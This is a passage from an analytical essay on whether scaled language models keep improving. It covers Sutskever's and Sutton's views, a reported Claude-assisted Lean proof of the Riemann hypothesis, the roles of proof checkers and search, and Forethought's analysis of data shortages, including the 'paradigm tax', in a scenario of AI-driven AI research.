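Sutskever told Patel that, from what people were saying, companies now spend more computing power on reinforcement learning than on pretraining. He thinks this brings back the problem of choosing training data, which pretraining had avoided by using everything. Teams now design practice tasks, and he suspects that they take inspiration from the tests they want their models to do well on. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while another student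 practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and has the better career. In his view, models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

Richard Sutton, whose "Bitter Lesson" many people cite in favour of scaling language models, has a more basic objection. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton*, he said that language models imitate people who understand the world instead of learning from the results of their own actions. He doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal, because the prediction doesn't change anything in the world, and he argues that without a goal there is no right answer to learn from.

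Patel replied that imitation gives a model a good starting point, which lets it get some answers right and then learn from those. Sutton granted that one could begin with human knowledge and add a scalable method later, but said that in practice this has always turned out badly because researchers become attached to the human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models.

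### The Riemann hypothesis

Some of the strongest evidence on this dispute is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed that was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026 after finding it with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

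Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that in October an unreleased OpenAI model worked on about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly from a single prompt each, and solved or made progress on 372 of them.

These results are hard to reconcile with a low ceiling on what the approach can do. The proof was not in the training text, so it is further evidence against Delton's view that networks mainly interpolate.

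The results don't show that more text was enough, though. Claude, like other leading models, was trained with reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. It also worked with a mathematician and had a program that could check whether a step was valid.

With a checker, a system can produce a flawless proof even if the model inside it is wrong most of the time. Suppose a model proves some lemma (a step on the way to a larger result) correctly once in a thousand attempts. After 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is over 99%, and the checker will find it. Without the checker, the user would not know which five or so of the 5,000 proofs were correct. The Riemann proof is therefore strong evidence that Claude can reach very deep arguments, but much weaker evidence that it is reliable on problems where nobody can check the answer. In the same year, the leading models still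 failed to copy long strings exactly.

The proof does not refute Sutton either, because he made an exception for mathematics in the interview with Patel. He argued that a system can have the goal of finding a proof and can compute the consequences of its assumptions, but has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world. The proof is evidence against his view that a language model is the wrong place to start, because the system that found it started as a language model.

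### Whether the additions are bias, data or neither

The claim that data replace assumptions still holds, with a broader meaning of "data", if the developers' additions count as data, but it is doubtful if they count as inductive bias. The additions don't all belong in the same category.

The graded attempts are data about which behaviour was right on a particular problem, so they can settle questions the text left open. For example, web text might fit both guessing confidently and checking one's work, but grades favour checking. Adding a few hundred sentence pairs that separate a grammatical rule from a shortcut has the same effect.

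But developers choose the problems and write the grading rules, and those choices contain assumptions about what matters. Similarly, when a designer trains an image network on flipped photographs, the designer's assumption reaches the network as examples. The model's inductive bias still determines how a habit learned on graded problems carries over to ungraded ones, which is the subject of Sutskever's complaint about generalisation.

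Search, meaning many attempts or longer reasoning when someone uses the model, uses computing power to find an answer to which the model already assigned some probability. It adds no examples and doesn't change the weights, so it is neither training data nor inductive bias. In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with computation, so on this point the recent systems fit his essay better than GPT-3 did.

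A proof checker that only filters finished answers doesn't change which answers the model is likely to produce, but it puts a hard limit on the whole system, since no invalid proof can get through. People wrote the rules of logic into the checker by hand instead of having a network learn them from text. These rules are about as strong as a built-in assumption can be, and because they are correct, they add no statistical bias.

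The strong scaling hypothesis needs amending. Developers could keep the same kind of network, but they had to add new sources of feedback, much as Brown and colleagues had expected. Gwern's 2020 essay had speculated about a system of this kind, in which a much larger transformer would be the backbone of an agent that learns and plans across thousands of tasks. In an October 2025 note, the editor marked that forecast "Roughly, yes".

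### Shortages of data and the "paradigm tax"

Whether the approach keeps working depends partly on whether the new sources of data last. Forethought, a research organisation, examined this for a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and speed up their own improvement. It separates three kinds of shortage:

| What is short | Example | Expected effect in that scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More text or tasks of a kind the developer already has | Small, since better methods need less data |
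| Quality | Demonstrations better than those of the best human experts | A slowdown once models pass human level |
| Coverage | Material on techniques that are new | An early slowdown, the "paradigm tax" |

High-quality data is scarce because most improvements so far have extracted something people had already made. Filtering removes bad pages, and companies pay experts to write out solutions or build practice tasks from existing software. There is nothing left to extract above the level of the best experts, so a model would have to produce better examples than it has ever seen, for instance by thinking about each one for a long time. Forethought expects this to be harder but possible, since setting and checking a difficult problem is usually easier than solving it.

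The paradigm tax concerns techniques that little has been written about. Current models understand the transformer because they trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs that discuss or use it, and the original paper was a tiny part of that. If an AI system invented something as important as the transformer, no such material would exist for the new technique, so the next model would understand it less well than the transformer. The system could add a paper about it to the training text, but a learner with poor sample efficiency gets little from one paper. The system would have to generate many varied examples, which takes computing power, and models often learn less from generated text than from human text.

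The low scores in obscure programming languages are some independent evidence that models do worse with tools that are rare in their training data. Some agents avoided this problem and did much better by writing Python programs that generated the unfamiliar code. That works as long as the familiar tools can express the new idea.

Forethought concludes that these shortages would slow the process, probably by less than a factor of two, without stopping it from accelerating. It reasons that every new technique starts without a body of text about it, so the handicap is about the same at each stage, and a constant handicap doesn't change whether each step is faster than the last. The conclusion would be weaker if each new technique were further from anything people have written about, because the handicap would then grow.

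The argument also relies on AI researchers finding a much more sample-efficient way to learn. Forethought is optimistic because, although trained networks transfer badly between tasks, learning methods transfer well. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the same training method, AlphaZero, produced networks that mastered both. The transformer was likewise extended from text to images and sound. This is true, but a method can transfer and still be very inefficient on the new task. Transformers needed thousands of times as many examples as LSTMs to learn to keep a running total.

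Forethought acknowledges that it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved. It estimates that if 1,000 people in a given job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, developers would have about 300 years of experience to train on. That is 100 times what a person needs for a job that takes three years to learn, but whether it is enough to train a model depends on sample efficiency. Patel estimated that self-driving systems have used at least 1,000 times as much practice as a teenager learning to drive. If other jobs required the same ratio, the recordings would supply only a tenth of the experience needed.
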